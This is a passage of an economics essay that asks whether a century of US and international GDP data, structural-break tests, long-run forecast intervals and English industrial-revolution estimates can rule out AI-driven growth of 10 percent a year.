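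This doesn't help anyone who expects growth of 10 percent. A rise of 8 points is nine standard errors, so any test would detect it. It is nearly certain that no explosion took place between 1880 and 1987, but that was not in dispute. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth is a more interesting case, because it implies a rise of 2 to 3 points. The test would probably have detected a change of that size, so a sceptic can fairly say that nothing since 1880 appears to have raised growth by as much as even the moderate forecasts predict for AI.

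Most of the imprecision comes from the years before 1929, when growth was nearly twice as volatile as after the war, so adding all the years since 1987 to the post-war average would shrink the standard error only from 0.89 to roughly 0.84.

The calculation also assumes that shocks to output are permanent. If output instead returns to a fixed trend line within each period, good and bad years cancel out, and average growth differs from the slope of the line only because of the gaps in the first and last years. With typical gaps of 8 percent before 1929 and 4 percent after 1950, the interval would shrink to about half a percentage point either way. The unit root dispute therefore matters here, because a sceptic who could establish the fixed trend would have a much stronger case that growth has been constant.

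### Reconstructed output before 1929

The data are also worst for the decades when growth was noisiest. Output figures for the years before 1929 come from a reconstruction that Nelson and Murray criticised, which estimates trends between benchmark years and uses indicators to fill in the fluctuations.

This smooths the series somewhat. Suppose growth ran at 3 percent for five years and 1 percent for the next five, with benchmarks ten years apart. The benchmarks alone would show 2 percent a year throughout, and the estimates would show the slowdown only to the extent that the indicators picked it up. Faster growth that lasted 30 years would raise the benchmarks themselves, so the method can't easily hide a long acceleration, though it can hide short spells of faster or slower growth and blur the date of a break.

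Errors in the benchmarks can distort measured growth. If the figure for 1880 is 10 percent too low, measured growth from 1880 to 1929 is too high by about 0.2 points a year. That is twice the difference Jones found between the two periods, though small compared with the width of the interval. The indicators may also make the early years look more volatile than they were, because a series built on goods exaggerates booms and slumps if goods production swings more than services production.

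### Other rich countries did change pace

The American result is unusual. Jones ran similar tests on 14 other advanced economies and found that growth was significantly higher in 1950–1987 than in 1900–1929 in six of them (Australia, Austria, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain), by 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points. The countries in the sample had already industrialised, so these increases do not reflect an initial shift from farming to factories.

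Ben-David and Papell (1994), in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, studied 16 countries over up to 130 years and estimated one break date for each from the data. The dates fell during the Second World War in Japan and most of continental Europe, around the First World War in Britain, Finland and Sweden, and between 1927 and 1929 in Australia, Canada and the United States. Output usually dropped sharply at the break and then grew faster than before. On average, growth in output per person after the break was about two and a half times the earlier rate.

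Most countries grew about twice as fast after their trend break as before it, even when Ben-David and Papell excluded the years of recovery. A country that has lost factories and railways gets a high return from rebuilding them, so it can grow quickly until it is back on its old path. To allow for this, Ben-David and Papell extended each country's pre-break trend, dropped the years after the break until output had caught up with that trend, and measured growth in the remaining years. The exceptions were the United States and Canada, which returned to roughly their old path and old growth rate.

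That procedure removes recovery from the war but not catching up with the United States. A country that was well behind the American level in 1939 could regain its own pre-war path by 1950 and still have decades' worth of foreign methods to adopt. Jones's figures fit catching up, since growth after 1950 declined steadily in the countries that had sped up most. In Japan it fell by about 1.8 percentage points per decade. Ben-David and Papell preferred an explanation based on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that upheavals break the hold of interest groups that block change. They found that larger falls in output preceded larger increases in growth, but recovery and catching up would produce the same correlation.

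Papell and Prodan (2014), in *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, tested three descriptions of a country's output against one another. Under a linear trend, output always returns to one line. Under a level shift, it moves to a higher or lower line with the same slope. Under a growth shift, the slope itself changes. The linear trend fitted only the United States and Canada, a level shift fitted three other rich countries, and a growth shift fitted seven rich countries and four Asian ones. They reported that recovery periods did not explain the results.

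Sobreira and colleagues sorted 23 countries in the same way, using data from 1870 to 2008 and tests that work whether or not output has a unit root. They placed nine in the constant-trend group, six in the level-shift group and eight in the growth-shift group. The table shows their classification beside Ben-David and Papell's growth rates, which end in 1989.

| Country | Growth per person before the break | Growth after the recovery years | Classification using data to 2008 |
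|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.7% | 1.9% | constant trend |
| Canada | 2.4% | 2.3% | constant trend |
| Britain | 1.1% | 1.7% | growth shift |
| Australia | 0.5% | 2.1% | constant trend |
| France | 1.2% | 3.1% | level shift |
| Japan | 1.9% | 5.6% | level shift |

For Australia, one of the two studies finds that growth quadrupled and the other finds no change. They also disagree about Japan and France, probably because they cover different dates. By 2008 fast growth had ended in both countries, leaving output at a higher level but growing at roughly its old rate.

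Kejriwal and Lopez (2010), in *Unit Roots, Level Shifts and Trend Breaks in Per Capita Output*, gave technical reasons to distrust the older results. The earlier procedure picks the year with the strongest evidence against a unit root, which may not be the year growth changed. Tests that examine level and slope together can also indicate unstable growth when only the level has changed. Any single country's classification is therefore unreliable. Still, all of these studies find lasting changes in growth somewhere, but none finds one in the United States.

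### Choosing the steadiest economy

People base the argument on the US series for two reasons. The first is that the United States leads in technology, which is a good reason because it has nothing to do with how straight the line looks. The second is that the line looks straight, but choosing the steadiest growth record from 20 countries makes growth look more stable than it usually is, even if every number is correct.

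Britain was arguably the leading economy for the first 40 years or more after 1870. According to *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), the United States overtook it in 1910 in GDP per person and in the late 1930s in productivity. If we follow the leading economy rather than the United States, growth in output per person rose from about 1.1 percent a year before the First World War to about 1.9 percent after 1940. Ben-David and Papell recount an earlier finding by Paul Romer that the growth rates of successive productivity leaders had risen since 1700.

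This weakens the claim that growth at the frontier is fixed, but it gives limited support to those who expect an AI-driven growth explosion, because an increase of 0.8 percentage points is modest next to a jump to 10 percent growth. The large increases, like Japan's, happened in countries that could copy technology from richer ones, and they faded as the income gap closed.

### Constant percentages or constant amounts

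Philippon also made a more radical challenge. All the tests above treat steady percentage growth as the normal case. Philippon looked at total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and asked whether it grows by a constant percentage or by a constant amount:

exponential model: A_{t+h} = A_t × e^{gh}

additive model: A_{t+h} = A_t + bh

Here A_t is productivity in year t, h is the number of years ahead, g is a growth rate and b is a fixed yearly increment. If American TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5 percent growth at first, 1.25 percent after 40 years, when productivity had doubled, and about 1 percent after 60. On this view, economists should have expected the productivity slowdown that has puzzled them since the 1970s, because the same yearly increase is a smaller share of a larger total.

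Philippon compared the two models by their forecasts. Each year he updated the trend, putting a weight of 5 or 10 percent on the newest observation, and used each model to forecast productivity 10 and 20 years ahead from only the data available at the time. With the 5 percent weight, the typical 10-year error was 4.7 percent of average productivity for the additive model and 6.4 percent for the exponential one. The 20-year errors were 6.9 and 11.2 percent. To test whether chance could explain the difference, he simulated 5,000 economies with exponential growth. The additive model was more accurate by as large a margin in only 2 percent of them, and in 4 percent of those that happened to slow down.

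*Is Growth Additive?* by Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) is the newest version of this work. It starts with a 90 percent probability on the exponential model and updates it according to how well each model forecast American TFP ten years ahead. The data were inconclusive until the 1960s but have since favored the additive model, whose probability is now close to 1. The additive model also forecast better in 22 of 23 countries, and professional forecasters' ten-year predictions resemble it more than the exponential model.

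The best reply is *Report likelihood ratios*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Philippon's original paper. The post calculates how much more probable the data are under one model than the other. For American TFP since 1954, the ratio is about 50 to 1 in favour of the additive model. But percentage growth has also become less volatile since 1954, and the additive model predicts this automatically, because noise of a constant size is a shrinking share of a growing total. Once both models allow volatility to decline, the ratio drops to about 1.56, which would raise someone's confidence in the additive model from 50 percent to 61 percent. On British data going back centuries, the exponential model fits much better if it is allowed as many breaks as the additive one.

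Jones and colleagues have since allowed volatility to change at several dates, and the additive model still receives nearly all the weight. Its advantage in simple forecast errors also doesn't depend on volatility in the same way. Still, much of the evidence seems to come from one event, a slowdown in percentage productivity growth, after which forecasts that extrapolated past percentage growth rates were repeatedly too high. Rich countries slowed at roughly similar times, so data from 23 of them provide far fewer than 23 independent confirmations.

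Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2016) reached a similar conclusion about GDP per person in *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, which compared linear and exponential models for 18 mature economies from 1960 to 2013 and cast doubt on exponential growth. Additive productivity growth does not by itself make GDP per person grow additively, because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital. If capital earns a third of income, as is usually assumed, output per hour grows about 1.5 times as fast as TFP. The additive model would put growth in output per hour at roughly 1.3 percent a year in 2023, and falling.

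Taken at face value, this gives sceptics a lower baseline than 2 percent. It also requires them to accept sudden accelerations in the past, because a single straight line does not fit American TFP since 1890. With productivity in 1890 set to 1, the yearly increment rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950, and neither model predicted this increase. Philippon's test for a break in the increments gives a Wald statistic of 21.72, compared with the 2.14 that Charles Jones found for growth in output per person. These results conflict less than they appear to, because increments get larger every year under exponential growth, so a test for a change in their average would find one even if the growth rate had never changed.

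One question raised on the blog The Roots of Progress is why computers have not produced a break of this kind, and whether one might still come, as electricity's did in the 1930s. Philippon's longer series, which uses British data before 1930 and American data afterwards, has earlier breaks around 1650 and 1830. The increment rises more than fourfold in 1830 and ninefold in 1930. In the American data alone, it rises about three and a half times in the 1930s, so part of the ninefold jump comes from switching countries in the year of the break.

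## Long-run forecast intervals and how they have performed

Tests for breaks look for changes that have already happened. Judging whether 10 percent growth is plausible over the next 20 years requires a forecast and some idea of how wrong it could be. Economists express this uncertainty as a prediction interval, a range meant to contain a future value with a stated probability. The earlier random-walk calculation gave a range of about half a percentage point either way for average growth over 25 years, but it assumed that forecasters know the underlying growth rate exactly and that the rate never changes.

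### From a century of growth rates to a range

Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, built intervals that drop both assumptions, at least for changes of ordinary size. Their method forecasts the average growth rate over the next h years from T years of past growth, in four steps.

1. Keep only the slow movements. The method matches past growth against 12 cosine waves. The slowest completes half a cycle over the whole sample and the fastest completes six. With data from 1901 to 2014, the fastest wave takes 19 years, so ordinary booms and recessions mostly drop out. The 114 growth rates shrink to 13 numbers, namely their average and one weight for each wave.
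2. Treat these numbers as normally distributed. Each is an average over many years of shocks, so a central limit theorem applies to them and to the future average, provided no single shock is large enough to dominate.
3. Allow a range of persistence, measured by a number d. At d = 0, a fast decade has no lasting effect on growth. At d = 1, growth is itself a random walk, so a fast decade raises expected growth for good. Below 0, slow growth tends to follow fast growth because output drifts back towards a trend line. (This d describes growth rates. The d that Caporale and Gil-Alana estimated describes the level of output and is higher by one.)
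4. Work out an interval for each d between −0.4 and 1, and use Bayes' rule to weight each d by how well it fits the data.

For d = 0 the interval has a simple formula:

average past growth ± t × s × √(1/T + 1/h)

Here s is the long-run standard deviation of growth, which includes slow swings as well as yearly noise. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.02 for a 67 percent interval and 1.78 for a 90 percent one. The term 1/h reflects future luck, which averages out as the horizon lengthens. The term 1/T reflects the error in estimating average growth from a limited past, which doesn't shrink however far ahead one looks. Higher values of d allow for the average itself to wander.

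Post-war American growth fits any d from −0.4 to 0.2 reasonably well. The data are less than about a twentieth as probable with d above 0.6 as with d = 0, which agrees with Jones's finding that a good decade does not permanently raise expected growth.

These intervals depend on the choice to weight every value of d equally before seeing the data, and they can contain the outcome less often than stated. In the least favourable case, a nominal 90 percent interval contains it only 81 percent of the time. Müller and Watson therefore also calculated a wider, robust version that keeps its stated probability across a larger family of growth patterns, including yearly variation around a slowly changing average growth rate.

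### The American intervals

The table gives the results for average yearly growth in US GDP per person, in percent, starting from the end of 2014. "Post-war" means data from 1947 on.

| Years ahead | 67% interval, data from 1901 | 90% interval, data from 1901 | 90% interval, post-war data | 90% robust interval, post-war data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 to 4.5 | −1.4 to 6.2 | 0.3 to 3.7 | 0.3 to 3.7 |
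| 25 | 0.9 to 3.4 | −0.1 to 4.3 | 0.7 to 3.0 | −0.3 to 3.0 |
| 50 | 1.2 to 2.9 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.8 to 2.8 | −0.6 to 2.9 |
| 75 | 1.4 to 2.7 | 0.7 to 3.3 | 0.9 to 2.7 | −0.9 to 3.2 |

As with the random walk, the range for average growth mostly narrows as the forecast horizon lengthens, while the range for the level of output widens. Growth of 0.7 percent a year for 75 years makes a country about 1.7 times as rich, and 3.3 percent a year makes it about 11 times as rich.

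The robust version widens the interval almost entirely at the bottom, because the sample ends in a slow decade and greater persistence means that slow growth might last. If the sample had ended in a boom, the interval would presumably have widened at the top instead.

The post-war 75-year forecast gives an 80 percent interval of 1.3 to 2.5 percent, roughly what the Congressional Budget Office published in 2005 using a different method. Müller and Watson attribute the match to two errors that cancel. The budget office ignored the uncertainty in its estimates of average growth and volatility, which makes an interval too narrow, and it ignored any pull back towards the trend line, which makes it too wide.

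Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15 percent growth lies outside every interval in the table. Moll and Imas's figure of 4.7 percent for 15 years, which would double income, is near the upper edge of the 90 percent range if the data start in 1901 and well outside it if they start in 1947. In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the median forecast was for total GDP to grow 2.5 percent a year. Experts who assumed rapid AI progress expected about 4 percent, or perhaps 3.5 percent per person. Even this rapid scenario is inside the long-sample range for 25 years, so one could believe it without believing that the historical pattern has ended.

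Including data from before 1947 roughly doubles the width of the 10-year forecast interval, because the Depression and the wars made growth so volatile.

### A forecast made as if in 1946

Müller and Watson imagined a forecaster using only data from 1901 to 1946 to estimate a range for average growth over the next 46 years. Average growth had been 1.86 percent and s was 8.54 points. With T and h both equal to 46, the square root in the formula is 0.209, so the 67 percent interval is 1.86 ± 1.02 × 8.54 × 0.209, or 0.1 to 3.7 percent. Actual growth from 1947 to 1992 averaged 2.1 percent.

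The outcome was near the middle of the range, which the authors considered implausibly wide in hindsight. If the forecaster had known how calm the post-war economy would be (s = 2.6), the interval would have been 1.3 to 2.4 percent. The authors added that the range was more reasonable than it looks now, because in 1946 some forecasters expected a return to the 1930s and others expected rapid growth.

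A single success is weak evidence, especially for an interval that covers everything from stagnation to nearly double the usual pace. The method projects the sample's volatility into the future, so its intervals are too wide when a calm period follows a turbulent sample, which does little harm, and too narrow when a turbulent period follows a calm sample. Anyone who uses the post-war data to rule out an AI boom risks relying on intervals that are too narrow.

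### How large a break the simulations allowed

Müller and Watson wrote that "post-sample breaks of arbitrary size can undermine any attempt at prediction". They tested their intervals against breaks like those that plausibly occurred in post-war American data, which is a reasonable standard for most uses.

The simulation closest to this debate was modelled on labour productivity. Growth fluctuated around an average that jumped up or down at random dates, about once every 10 years in one version and once every 65 years in another. In the most severe versions, the middle half of the total changes in average growth over 65 years spanned 1.5 percentage points. With about one jump per sample, that implies a jump of roughly three-quarters of a point. In these versions, the 90 percent intervals contained the outcome 88 percent of the time with the rarer jumps and 85 percent of the time with the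 more frequent ones. The robust intervals contained it 91 and 90 percent of the time, respectively.

The intervals still perform well under changes like the productivity slowdown of the 1970s. But a move from 2 to 10 percent growth is more than ten times as large as the single jump in that simulation, so we should not expect the coverage figures to apply to it.

The theory behind the intervals has the same limit. It allows the growth rate to wander, but it requires year-to-year changes in growth to have a stable distribution, with an average of zero and the same spread in the future as in the past. This rules out a steady upward trend in growth. The central limit theorem also requires that no single shock matter much. Müller and Watson acknowledged that rare economic catastrophes could violate this condition if they were large enough to move a long-run average. An AI-driven explosion would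 pose the same problem, but by raising growth instead of lowering it.

### Testing the intervals on 136 series

A forecasting method is well calibrated if, for example, about 68 of every 100 of its 68 percent intervals contain the actual outcome. Checking this for 25-year forecasts requires long historical records. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) uses 136 annual series of about 150 years each. The series cover 10 variables, including growth in GDP per person, inflation and interest rates, with 7 to 18 countries for each variable.

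For each series they took the first 48 years, forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, moved forward one year and repeated the exercise to the end of the data. For GDP per person in a typical country, the first forecast used 1871–1918 and the last 10-year forecast covered 2011–2020. Of the 136 series, 92 did not look like random walks, and these include all the growth rates. The table shows the share of 68 percent intervals that contained the outcome in the median case, with the range for the middle half of cases in brackets. (There are 184 cases because they ran each series twice, once with a moving window of 48 years and once with all earlier years.)

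| Forecasting model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year independent | 50% (39–66) | 42% (27–63) | 27% (13–59) |
| Part of last year's deviation carries over | 70% (61–80) | 66% (53–78) | 54% (28–80) |
| Müller–Watson with unknown d | 73% (66–80) | 67% (55–77) | 58% (32–81) |
| Random walk | 95% (90–97) | 98% (95–99) | 100% (98–100) |

The second and third models are fairly well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, but no model is at 50 years. The random walk, which lets the growth rate drift without limit, has forecast poorly. Its intervals almost always contain the outcome, but only because they are very wide, typically 14 times as wide at 25 years as those of the model that treats years as independent.

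For GDP per person across the 17 countries, about a quarter of one year's deviation typically carried over to the next, which is almost exactly Jones's estimate for the United States. The median estimate of d was −0.2, which indicates a slight pull back towards the trend line.

Defenders of the 2 percent baseline can cite this record. The models have constant parameters, with no breaks, no new technologies and no theory of growth. The forecasts covered the Depression, a world war, the post-war boom and the slowdown of the 1970s, and growth changed pace in several of the countries. Disputed AI forecasts mostly concern the next 10 to 25 years, the horizons at which the simple models did well. Making the intervals wide enough to be calibrated also barely worsened their results on a standard score that penalises both long intervals and misses. Lunsford and West mention an earlier study by Clive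 Granger and Yongil Jeon in which actual GDP almost always fell inside 90 percent intervals drawn 10 and 15 years ahead. A forecaster who departs from such models because of a new technology should explain why it will do what earlier ones did not.

I think that argument holds for ordinary forecasts.

The evidence for these intervals is weaker for rare, large changes, partly because there are few independent tests. The forecasts overlap heavily, so a country with 93 ten-year forecasts has at most 10 that don't share years. There are only 4 at a 25-year horizon and 2 at 50 years. Countries also went through the same wars and slumps, so their results aren't independent of one another. Lunsford and West chose 68 percent intervals because testing 90 or 95 percent intervals would need longer records than exist.

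The other reason is that a 68 percent interval tests the middle of the distribution, and an explosion would be in the tail. Suppose there had been a 5 percent chance in every 25-year period that growth would leave its historical range, and that a model omitted this chance but was otherwise perfect. Its intervals would contain the actual outcome 0.95 × 68 = 65 percent of the time instead of 68. That difference is too small to notice when success rates range from 55 to 77 percent across series. The test therefore supports using these models for typical outcomes, but its results would be much the same whether the chance of a new regime was 5 percent or zero.

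### Borrowing information from 113 countries

One response to scarce data is to use more countries. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, modelled GDP per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. Log output in each country is the sum of two parts:

y_{i,t} = f_t + c_{i,t}

The common part f_t follows average output in the rich countries and represents the technological frontier. The country part c_{i,t} is the gap between country i and the frontier, and it closes extremely slowly. By the model's estimate, half of any gap for the United States would remain after about 400 years. Growth in f_t is the sum of yearly noise and a trend rate that wanders but returns very gradually to a long-run average.

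Pooling the countries prevents some implausible forecasts. If the model uses only South Korea's own record, its median forecast is that Koreans will be more than six times as rich as Americans in 100 years. When the model uses all the countries together, it forecasts that fast growers will slow down as they approach the frontier.

The median growth forecast for the frontier is 1.9 percent a year over the next century, with a 67 percent interval of 0.9 to 2.7 percent. For the United States, the 67 percent interval is 0.6 to 2.7 percent over 50 years and 0.7 to 2.6 percent over 100. For individual countries, the 90 percent intervals over 50 years are typically about 5 percentage points wide. These intervals are wide for a model with so much data, but they centre on roughly the past growth rate.

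The width depends heavily on how much the trend rate can vary, and here the data provide almost no help. The authors started with a prior for the standard deviation of the trend rate that averaged about 1 percentage point and excluded anything above 2. After 118 years of data from 113 countries, their estimate had barely moved from the prior. They reran the model with different priors:

| Prior for variation in trend growth | Median frontier growth, next 100 years | 67% interval |
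|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 2.0% | 1.3 to 2.6% |
| Baseline | 1.9% | 0.9 to 2.7% |
| One and a half times as large | 1.8% | 0.5 to 2.9% |

Müller and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that their prior seemed reasonable to them but that "others might have different priors". This is perhaps their most important finding for the AI debate. People who disagree about how far trend growth can move will not settle the matter by studying the GDP record more closely, because even this much data does little to answer the question.

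They also made forecasts as if from 1977, 1987 and 1997. All six forecasts of frontier growth were somewhat too high, with outcomes between the 20th and 41st percentiles of the predicted ranges, which is unremarkable for so few overlapping forecasts. The 1977 forecasts of the country gaps were too optimistic, and about half the countries ended in the lowest quarter of their predicted range. The 1987 and 1997 forecasts of the gaps were reasonably calibrated.

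*The Social Cost of Carbon*, a later paper that needed growth projections for 100 to 300 years ahead, censored the extremes of the distribution. Its appendix describes some levels of GDP per person in the outermost tails, such as below the 1st percentile or above the 99th, as implausible. Censoring is sensible for estimating climate damage, but it means that the treatment of the part of the distribution where a growth explosion would be rests on judgment rather than the statistical record.

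### Seven standard deviations

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, surveyed experts and reported a median forecast of 2.1 percent annual growth in world GDP per person from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. They stressed that this was substantially more uncertainty than existing forecasts implied. That means about a two-thirds chance of growth between 1.0 and 3.2 percent, very close to the 113-country model's range of 1.1 to 3.0 percent for the world over 100 years. The agreement is less reassuring because the survey's designers gave the experts a century of historical growth rates.

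If the survey's distribution is normal, we can calculate how unlikely fast growth is. Sustained growth of 10 percent is (10 − 2.1) / 1.1 = 7.2 standard deviations above the median. The table also shows two less extreme paths.

| Path of world growth per person, 2010–2100 | Average growth | Standard deviations above the median | Normal-curve probability of at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% throughout | 10% | 7.2 | 1 in 3 trillion |
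| 2.1% until 2040, then 10% | 7.3% | 4.7 | 1 in 900,000 |
| 2.1%, except for 15 years at 10% | 3.4% | 1.2 | 1 in 8 |

The last row shows why the forecast horizon matters. A 15-year boom at 10 percent growth would be extraordinary by historical standards, but a 90-year average that included it would not be unusual. Intervals for long averages are therefore poor evidence against a short explosion.

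The figure of 1 in 3 trillion is an extrapolation from a fitted curve. The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015) describes the method in an early version of the survey with 11 experts. Each expert gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of future growth, and the researchers fitted normal curves to the answers. No expert gave an opinion about anything above the 90th percentile, so the probabilities of higher growth come from the shape of the curve.

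The estimated probability of 10 percent growth depends heavily on how the experts' answers are turned into a curve. The combined curve in the early version had a mean of 2.29 percent and a standard deviation of 1.15 points, which gives growth of 10 percent or more a probability of 1 in 100 billion. The experts' individual means ranged from 0.6 to 4.3 percent, and their standard deviations from 0.17 to 2.16 points. Averaging the 11 separate curves, instead of fitting one curve to the averaged answers, gives a probability of about 1 in 100,000, which is a million times higher. Nearly all of that probability comes from one expert with a wide range.

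If an expert saw a 2 percent chance of a new regime with 10 percent growth and otherwise agreed with the final survey's distribution, their median would rise by only 0.03 points and their 90th percentile would rise from 3.5 to 3.6 percent. Most people round their answers by more than that, so the survey can't be used to tell whether someone gives an explosion a 2 percent chance or thinks it is impossible. A normal curve fitted to either set of answers puts the probability at practically zero. To get a usable probability, a forecaster has to combine the stable model with an explicit model of change, which requires an estimate of how often growth regimes end.

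## The industrial revolution as a change of growth regime

Income per person can't have been growing by 2 percent a year for very long, as the economist Paul Romer showed with a short calculation. If it was $40,000 in 2000 and had grown at that rate for the previous 1,000 years, it would have been a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000. Nobody could have survived on that, so growth must once have been far slower.

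Pritchett's *Divergence, Big Time* (1997) estimates the lowest income a whole population could live on at $250 per person a year, in 1985 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. No country had sustained less, and the lowest five-year average on record was $275, in Ethiopia in the early 1960s. At $250, people would get roughly 1,600 calories a day, while productive work takes at least 2,000. Pritchett also estimated that about 765 of every 1,000 young children would have died at that income in 1870, and a population shrinks if more than 600 die.

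British income in 1870 was $2,740 on the same scale, 11 times the floor. Income growing at 2 percent a year takes 121 years to rise 11-fold, so Britain can't have grown steadily at that pace from any date before about 1750. Over the thousand years to 1870, its average growth can't have exceeded 0.24 percent a year. The exact floor makes little difference, since halving it would add only 35 years to the 121.

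Pritchett used the floor to show that poor countries had fallen far behind rich ones. In a review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who tested the American series) applied it to growth over time and concluded that growth must have been close to zero for most of history. The argument limits only average growth, so it is consistent with long booms that later collapsed. It also can't distinguish a sudden jump from a slow acceleration. That requires data from before and after the change, and England's records are unusually rich.

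### Four estimates of the English change

In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per person rose 87 percent between 1760 and 1831. By 1985 Nicholas Crafts had cut this to 29 percent, lowering annual growth from about 0.9 percent to under 0.4 percent (Wrigley 2003, *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*). Estimates for the mid-nineteenth century had changed little, so the revision implied that Britain was already much richer in 1760, with national output about 60 percent larger than Deane and Cole had supposed. Crafts's figures show hardly any break in growth. Output per person grew 0.31 percent a year from 1700 to 1760, barely grew from 1760 to 1780, then grew 0.35 percent a year until 1801 and 0.52 percent from 1801 to 1831.

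The older standard index of British industrial production covered only 56 percent of industrial output and scaled up its components to represent the rest. Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010) explain in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* that this in effect doubled the weight of cotton and iron, the two fastest-growing industries. Crafts and Knick Harley corrected the weights, which lowered the estimate of industrial growth.

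The longest output series comes from a group led by Stephen Broadberry. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, describes how they estimated farming, industry and services separately and divided the total by population. Their farming estimates use manorial accounts of crops and livestock for 1270 to 1492, inventories of dead farmers' estates for 1553 to 1720, and farm accounts for later years. For 1492 to 1553, the group estimated how much food people would have bought at the wages and prices of the time. They assumed output from housing and domestic service grew in line with population, which builds some stability into the series. On their figures, output per person grew 0.18 percent a year from the 1270s to 1700, then 0.19, 0.44 and 0.74 percent a year over the next three half-centuries.

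Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, extended this series to 1913 and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of output per person, with the slope changing in 1663, 1707 and 1822. Growth was 0.03 percent a year before 1663, 0.84 percent from 1663 to 1707, 0.27 percent from 1707 to 1822 and 1.03 percent afterwards, with a 95 percent interval of 0.97 to 1.09 for the last figure. The Black Death of 1348 raised output per person by 36 percent but did not change its growth rate.

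Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, avoided output data and worked from wages and population. They began with a simple relation:

w = φ + a − αl

Here w is the log of the real wage, l the log of the number of workers, a the log of productivity and φ a constant. Land is fixed, so extra workers lower the wage, and α measures by how much. The Black Death killed a large share of the workforce for reasons unrelated to wages, and comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives α = 0.70, which means one percent more workers lowers wages by 0.7 percent. Any change in wages not due to population counts as a change in productivity. In the 1630s England had almost exactly the same wages and population as around 1300, which implies that productivity had not grown in more than 300 years. After that, wages and population rose together.

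"When Did Growth Begin?" by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson estimates that productivity growth in England most probably began in 1600, with a 60 percent probability that the break came before 1640 and 73 percent before 1680. The paper imposes a second break in 1810 instead of estimating its date. Productivity grew by 0.2 percent a year between the breaks and 0.5 percent after 1810. The post-1810 figure depends heavily on the model. It was nearly 2 percent a year in the simplest version and about 1.6 percent with capital added. It fell to 0.5 percent only when the model allowed land to become less important in production as coal replaced muscle power.

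| Work | What it measures | Growth, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Crafts, in Wrigley | output per person | 0.31 in 1700–60; 0.52 in 1801–31 |
| Broadberry and van Leeuwen | output per person | 0.32 in 1700–1830; 1.2 in 1830–70 |
| Crafts and Mills | output per person | 0.03 to 1663; 0.84 to 1707; 0.27 to 1822; 1.03 to 1913 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues | productivity | 0 to 1600; 0.2 to 1810; 0.5 afterwards |

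### Why the dates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from whether growth is measured in output per person or in total GDP. Output per person grew no faster in the first half of the nineteenth century (0.74 percent a year) than in the half-century after the Black Death (0.76) or in the late seventeenth century (0.82). But population fell by about 1 percent a year after the plague and rose by 1.3 percent a year after 1800. When population falls, the survivors have more land each, so output per person rises without new technology. The economist Simon Kuznets considered growth in both population and income per person the mark of a modern economy, and by that test the early nineteenth century was new. The change in total GDP is larger and earlier. Crafts and Mills date it to 1781, when growth rose from 0.6 to 2.0 percent a year.

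The dating is also less exact than the narrow intervals suggest. Crafts and Mills chose the break dates by eye, guided by the Broadberry group's narrative, and tried nearby years to see which fitted best. Zivot and Andrews objected to this practice in the American debate. When Crafts and Mills fitted a smooth trend that could bend at any time, its standard errors were around 0.8 percentage points, and no difference in growth between periods was statistically significant. An earlier study of the same series that allowed exactly two breaks placed them in 1582 and 1853.

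I think the change is close to certain, because the subsistence argument supports it without any of these models, but its date could be anywhere between 1600 and 1850. England is also an example of the problem Perron described. A unit root test on the whole period after 1663 does not come close to rejecting a unit root, while separate tests on the segments between breaks all reject it. A statistician who ignored the breaks would have concluded that every shock to British output was permanent.

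### A forecaster in 1750

Suppose a forecaster in 1750 had the whole reconstructed record, which nobody did at the time, and projected it forward. One way is to assume a fixed trend line. The slope could be 0.27 percent a year, the rate Crafts and Mills found for the period after 1707, with their margin of error for the slope and typical gaps from the line of about 7 percent. This gives the forecaster an advantage, since the slope is estimated from data up to 1822.

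A more cautious method treats each half-century as one observation. The Broadberry group's series has nine of them between the 1300s and the 1750s, with growth ranging from −0.14 to 0.82 percent a year. Their average is 0.21 and their standard deviation 0.36. The Müller–Watson formula for growth without persistence then gives this 90 percent range for average growth over the next m half-centuries:

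0.21 ± 1.86 × 0.36 × √(1/9 + 1/m)

Chaining the growth rates of Broadberry and van Leeuwen to 1870 and of Broadberry after that gives the actual outcome.

| Year | Actual output per person (1750 = 1) | 90% range, fixed trend | 90% range, half-century averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 1.65 | 1.2 to 1.5 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| 1900 | 2.7 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.7 to 2.7 |
| 2000 | 11.5 | 1.7 to 2.3 | 0.7 to 4.2 |

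The fixed-trend forecast had already failed by 1850, and by 2000 output was five times the top of its range. The cautious forecast did much better than I expected. Output was well inside its range in 1850 and at the upper edge in 1900, and the forecast failed badly only in the twentieth century. Average growth from 1750 to 2000 was almost 1 percent a year, which the cautious method would have given a probability of about 1 in 400.

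The forecast range was wide because the medieval and early modern record contained two half-centuries of fast growth. A record that looks flat over 450 years can still contain large swings, and a forecast range that accounts for them can be wide enough to include the first 150 years of growth under a new regime.

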